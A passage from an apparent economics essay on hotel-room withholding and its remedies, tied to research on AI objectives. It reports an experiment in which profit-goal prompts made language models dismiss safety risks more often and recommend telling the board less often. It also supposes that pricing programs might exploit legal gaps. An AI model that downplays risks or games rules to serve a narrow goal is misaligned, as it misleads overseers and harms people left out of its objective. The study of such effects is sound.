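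| Night | Rooms worth filling | Profit only | Weight of 2/3 | $100 charge | $50 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Original, but each guest costs $40 | 150 | 80 | 120 | 130 | 150 |
| Busy | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150, but 250 people want one |
| Slack | 80 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 70 |

### What the designer has to know

When each guest costs $40, the weight that fills the hotel is 14/15 rather than 2/3. With a weight of 1, the program would maximize total value and so give the right number of rooms on all four nights. But it would also count a dollar for the hotel the same as a dollar for a guest. On the slack night it would charge $40, which leaves the owner nothing to pay for the building.

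Consumer surplus does not appear in the hotel's accounts. If 100 people book at $100, their total surplus might be $5,000 or, if none of them would have paid more than $110, about $500. The program doesn't need the total, because a $1 price cut gives each existing guest $1 and the hotel knows how many guests it has. It does need to know how many more people would book at the lower price, and the hotel may have no record of people who saw the original price and left. Estimates of how customers respond to price can differ widely, as they did for the large airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, and an outsider would find it hard to check a surplus figure based on such an estimate.

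To set the charge, a regulator has to know how much revenue the hotel loses by selling its last room, and how many rooms are usable. An owner who closes 50 rooms on the pretext of renovation pays no charge, sells the other 100 at $100 each and gains $2,500. A power company can gain in a similar way by falsely reporting an outage. On the slack night, the charge pushes the price down to $30, so ten guests get rooms that cost more to provide than they are worth to those guests.

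The charge also penalizes useful reserves. In the airline example, with fares of $400 and $100, Littlewood's rule protects about 37 seats for late travellers. If the airline had to pay t for every empty seat, the rule would become

P(D ≥ y) = (L + t)/(H + t)

When t is $100, the ratio rises from 1/4 to 2/5 and the airline protects only 32 or 33 seats, which is too few if the fares match what travellers think their trips are worth.

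A cap has to match the price that just fills the hotel, which changes from night to night. On the busy night, a hotel with no cap fills every room at $150. Under the $50 cap, 250 people want the 150 rooms. If the rooms go to whoever books first, regardless of how much they value the stay, guests get $26,250 of value on average instead of $33,750. This $7,500 loss is twice the loss from withholding rooms on the original night.

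A price cap set below cost can also stop anyone from building a hotel. Suppose building and financing a room costs $60 a night, and demand is the same as on the original night. With no cap, a single owner builds 70 rooms and charges $130. With a cap of $65, the owner builds 135, because restricting the number of rooms no longer raises the price. With a cap of $50, the owner builds none.

### How a socially minded company might price AI

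Some AI companies say they aim to benefit society as well as make a profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, work out what such a company should charge if it has a monopoly on an AI that can replace people in a certain job. They start from the marginal revenue rule for a profit maximizer, written as

(P − MC)/P = 1/e

where P is the price, MC is marginal cost and e is the elasticity of demand. A socially minded company replaces the 1 with a number M. In the simplest case M = 1 − μ, where μ is the weight on households' welfare relative to profit. The hotel has no marginal cost, so the left side is 1, and at $50 the elasticity is one third. M must therefore be one third and μ two thirds, the same weight as before.

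M has two further terms. One raises the price if the AI competes mainly with poorer workers and lowers the price if it competes mainly with richer ones. The other always raises the price because it reflects a wish to avoid wage losses.

Lehr and Restrepo calculated prices for 525 US occupations, assuming an AI that does the work at half the cost of human labor. Where the company in the table values household benefits or workers' wages, it gives up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to households, or for $2 of wages saved for the average displaced worker. The planner gives equal weight to welfare and stable wages, and no extra weight to profit.

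| Who sets the price, and for what | Markup over cost at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Company: profit | 32% | 50% |
| Company: profit and household welfare | about 15% | 20% |
| Company: profit and stable wages | above 32% | 50% |
| Company: all of these, with extra weight on the poor | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid | 20% |
| Planner | 7% for low-paid jobs, under 1% for high-paid | 0% |

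The case for pricing near cost is that a monopolist restricts its sales, so many people who would pay more than the cost go without. Under the paper's demand formula, a company that values household welfare sells about 70% more AI work at launch than one that values only profit. Adding concern for the poor to the objective hardly changes this, because low-paid workers often live in better-off households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no wages to lose.

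The case for a higher price is strongest at launch, before workers have had time to move to other jobs. Lehr and Restrepo assume that about 4% of workers leave the affected occupation each year, so the case weakens over time. Until then, a company that cares about both profit and stable wages sells even less than one that only maximizes profit, so adding a social goal can increase withholding.

Lehr and Restrepo draw a different lesson for governments. A monopolist's high price already protects workers at the expense of consumers, so a tax on AI would hurt consumers further while giving workers only modest extra protection. This argument depends on the company having considerable market power. When several AI companies compete, prices are closer to cost, and protecting workers becomes a stronger reason to raise them. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks from AI. Restrepo discloses that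 he is on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, one of the companies whose stated mission the paper discusses.

### Who chooses the weights

Lehr and Restrepo chose the weights on welfare and wages to illustrate the formula. They took the extra weight on the poor from estimates of the values implicit in the US tax system. On those estimates, a company would give up $1 of profit to raise incomes at the bottom of the distribution by $1.90, or incomes at the top by $3. If the company cared ten times as much about redistribution, it would halve its markup on AI that replaces the best-paid workers.

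People can reasonably disagree about these numbers. The term for stable wages includes a cashier's lost pay but not the benefit of the cheaper goods the cashier can now buy, a choice that a trade union might defend and a consumer group might oppose. Even the hotel's weight of 2/3 is a value judgment, because it counts a guest's dollar as two thirds of the owner's and makes no distinction between rich and poor guests.

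Any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Better data would not settle the disagreement over that judgement, and whatever a society decides will conflict with some people's values.

### Goals that leave something out

Leaving guests out of the goal altogether can do them great harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that such omissions can be very harmful in a model where people care about several features of the world, these features compete for limited resources, and an AI's goal includes only some of them.

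The theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Under these conditions, an AI that keeps optimizing a fixed incomplete goal will eventually push welfare below any given level, however low. As long as an omitted feature can still fall, the AI can sacrifice a little more of it to gain something that its goal includes.

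Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its users and owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the program optimizes only revenue and engagement. Total welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls as the program sacrifices diversity and well-being.

The hotel's program also has an incomplete objective, but the damage stops much sooner. Raising the price from $50 to $100 reduces guests' surplus and increases revenue. Raising it above $100 reduces both, so the program stops there. Guests can also stay at home, which limits their losses. Leaving rooms empty wastes $3,750 of a possible $18,750, or 20%.

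The clairvoyant monopolist in Pigou's example fills every room but leaves guests no surplus, as the theorem leads one to expect when the objective omits that surplus. A fall in buyers' surplus is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity a seller wastes. California's electricity buyers were closer to the theorem's conditions than hotel guests are, because the utilities had to buy power for their customers at almost any price.

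Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The AI could leave the features omitted from its objective unchanged, or people could keep checking the results and updating the objective. In the paper's model, combining the two leads to the best possible outcome.

Regular updates and a rule against reducing guests' surplus are both difficult to apply to withholding. If the program took over a full hotel, the rule would work like the $50 cap. If it took over when the price was already $100, the rule would protect a surplus of only $5,000, and 50 rooms could stay empty. Regular updates help only if people can see the harm, and here it falls partly on people who never booked, so the owner would see satisfied guests and high revenue.

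Including everything people value in the objective may not be enough either. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when it is harmful to maximize a simplified measure, such as test scores in place of education. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that omit something. Cross and colleagues therefore study goals that include all the features but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant with a goal that includes both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. With the wrong trade-off, it can sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

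The theorem shows that such goals exist, but it doesn't show that designers are likely to choose them. In the hotel example, a moderately wrong weight does limited damage. With a weight of 1/2 instead of 2/3, the program sells about 133 rooms at $67 and recovers nearly three quarters of the lost value. Including a rough estimate of consumer surplus may therefore be much better than leaving it out.

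### Why a complete contract would still leave rooms empty

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's goal with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state the right reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't verify everything that matters. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which can produce too many outputs for a designer to specify a reward for each.

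Human workers manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it could lead to a pay deduction, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need some way to consult the same laws and customs.

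The comparison fits withholding less well. Knocking over the vase harms the employer, who forgot to mention it, but the hotel's owner may be delighted with 50 empty rooms and a record month. Even a complete contract between the owner and the program would leave those rooms empty, because the people harmed by withholding are not parties to the contract. Law and custom don't clearly fill this gap either, since withholding is not always illegal and few people would think a hotel manager rude for charging $100.

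According to contract theory, an employer should sometimes reward measurable work less strongly. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. This works because teachers have other reasons to teach well, whereas a pricing program only maximizes its objective. Halving the reward for each dollar of revenue leaves the best price at $100, since half of $10,000 is still more than half of $7,500. The designer has to add a term that can outweigh revenue, such as a weight on guests' surplus.

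Another idea from that literature is to "sell the firm" to the agent, so that it receives the full return on its decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving a photo-tagging program some credit for the social network's overall success, so that it avoids labels that offend users. A similarly broad goal for the casino-hotels in Atlantic City would count what guests spend on gambling and so favour fuller hotels. It would not fill more rooms in the 150-room hotel, whose owner already receives the full return and earns more by leaving rooms empty.

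### When only one seller changes its goal

Suppose two owners have 75 rooms each in the same city, and the original demand line applies to the city as a whole. At the Nash equilibrium, each sells about 67 rooms at $67. If one owner switches to a program that fills all 75, the price falls, and the other now does best by selling 62 or 63. That cancels half of the increase in rooms sold, leaving the city with 12 or 13 empty rooms instead of 17.

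A charge that applies to every seller avoids this problem. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) surveys ways to make learning agents pay for the harm they do to others. A central authority can tax the harm, but it has to know fairly accurately how much each unit costs society and be able to collect the money. It can instead limit the total harm and issue permits that agents trade among themselves. The market then sets the price, but someone still has to choose the limit and check that agents stay within it.

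A third option is a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each agent pays for the harm it causes the others, as in the auction of airline seats described earlier. In the single-owner hotel, closing 50 rooms costs guests $6,250 in surplus and earns the owner $2,500. An owner who had to pay that $6,250 would keep every room open. Unlike the fixed $100 per room, such a charge would adjust to each night's demand, but setting it requires knowing how much guests value their stay.

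The mechanism gets this information from the agents' own reports. Ng and colleagues explain that no agent can gain by lying about its valuation, because of the way the mechanism calculates payments. A hotel could use a version of this auction in which the 150 highest bidders each pay the 151st bid, which here is $49. That fills the hotel and brings in $7,350. But an owner who puts only 100 rooms into the auction sells them for $99 each and makes $9,900. The auction gets honest bids from guests, but someone still has to count the rooms to find out whether the owner is holding any back.

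### Flying planes to keep a slot

A regulator could require sellers to use their capacity, as Europe does at its busiest airports. Airlines there receive slots, which are rights to take off or land at a particular time. An airline normally keeps a slot for the next season only if it uses the slot at least 80% of the time. Without this rule, a large airline could hold unused slots just to keep competitors out.

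The rule counts flights regardless of how many passengers they carry. When travel collapsed in early 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep their slots, until the EU suspended the rule that March. It later brought the rule back with a lower threshold. Lufthansa said it would operate about 18,000 unnecessary flights, including some with passengers, in the winter of 2021–22 to protect its slots. The European Commission disputed that its rules forced airlines to fly empty planes.

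Using a slot is only a means of getting people where they want to go. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which confusing means and ends even slightly produces a goal that leads to bad results when an AI optimizes it.

The same can happen with an occupancy target. On the slack night, when each guest costs $40, a program that maximizes occupancy gives rooms away to 120 people. Forty of them value the stay at less than $40, which wastes $800. A profit-maximizing program also wastes $800, because it sells only 40 of the 80 rooms worth filling. A better rule for airports might let an airline give up a slot for one season without losing it permanently, so that another airline could use it.

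### Adding "maximize profitability" to a prompt

A company that uses a language model can state its goal in a sentence instead of a formula. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether such a sentence affects judgements unrelated to prices. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each read a document that described a possible safety problem and included a reassuring explanation from an expert inside the company. In one document, near-accidents were several times as frequent on the third shift as on the others, and a manager attributed the difference to that shift's good reporting habits.

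Some prompts included a paragraph that made profitability the model's "primary objective" and warned against both raising routine matters and missing serious risks. Across 3,600 trials, this paragraph raised the share of responses that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Almost all the models' written reasoning still acknowledged the risk, but more of it used financial arguments to set the risk aside.

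The effect varied widely by model. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk about 21 percentage points more often, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly changed. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell to about 3 points when the model reasoned for longer. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

In a further comparison without the warnings, So gave four of the models different goals. Telling a model to maximize profit increased dismissals by 8.3 points, and telling it to maximize efficiency or growth increased them by 9.7. A goal that combined profit with safety still produced an increase of 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance, as did one that mentioned stakeholders. A goal of safety alone made no difference. As with prompts against collusion, adding safety or stakeholders to the goal was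 not a reliable fix.

According to So, this last result rules out simple obedience, because a model that only followed instructions would have become more cautious when told to put safety first. But the models may already have prioritized safety when the prompt gave no goal. In that case, the safety instruction would have added nothing, and the profit instruction would have changed their behaviour because they obeyed it.

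Decisions to withhold capacity can depend on judgements similar to those in the experiment, such as whether a small leak is serious enough to shut down a power plant. A model with a profit goal might rate the leak as serious when idling the plant would raise the price, and as minor when the company had sold the power in advance. The experiment did not involve prices or capacity, so it did not test this.

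### Leaving the rules to regulators

Many economists would not change the seller's objective. Lehr and Restrepo trace the traditional view to Milton Friedman's 1970 essay, which argued that a company's only obligation is to maximize value for its shareholders. On this view, companies should maximize profit within the law, and governments should change the law if the results are bad.

The argument is fairly strong in the case of withholding. Profit is easy to measure, and hotel managers have no mandate from voters to decide how much a guest's dollar should count. A rule also binds every seller, so a competitor can't undo it. In economic theory, profit-seeking leads to an efficient result when no seller has market power and the market has no other failures. If three owners had 50 rooms each in the example, each would maximize its own revenue by selling all 50. A competition authority could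 fill the city's hotels by blocking mergers between their owners, without inspecting any software.

Regulation can also make it easier for a company to price near cost. Lehr and Restrepo find that the more a government redistributes through taxes, the less reason a socially minded AI company has to keep its price high to protect workers. The planner in their model charges less than a company with the same social goals because the company still wants a profit, so those goals only partly substitute for regulation.

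But laws are incomplete for the same reasons as contracts. A regulator that writes a rule against keeping rooms empty has to foresee that a seller might falsely claim to be renovating them, and it usually depends on the seller for data on costs and capacity. A program that maximizes profit within the law can find gaps faster than legislators close them. Rules also take time to introduce. California's must-offer rule came about ten months after electricity prices soared in June 2000.
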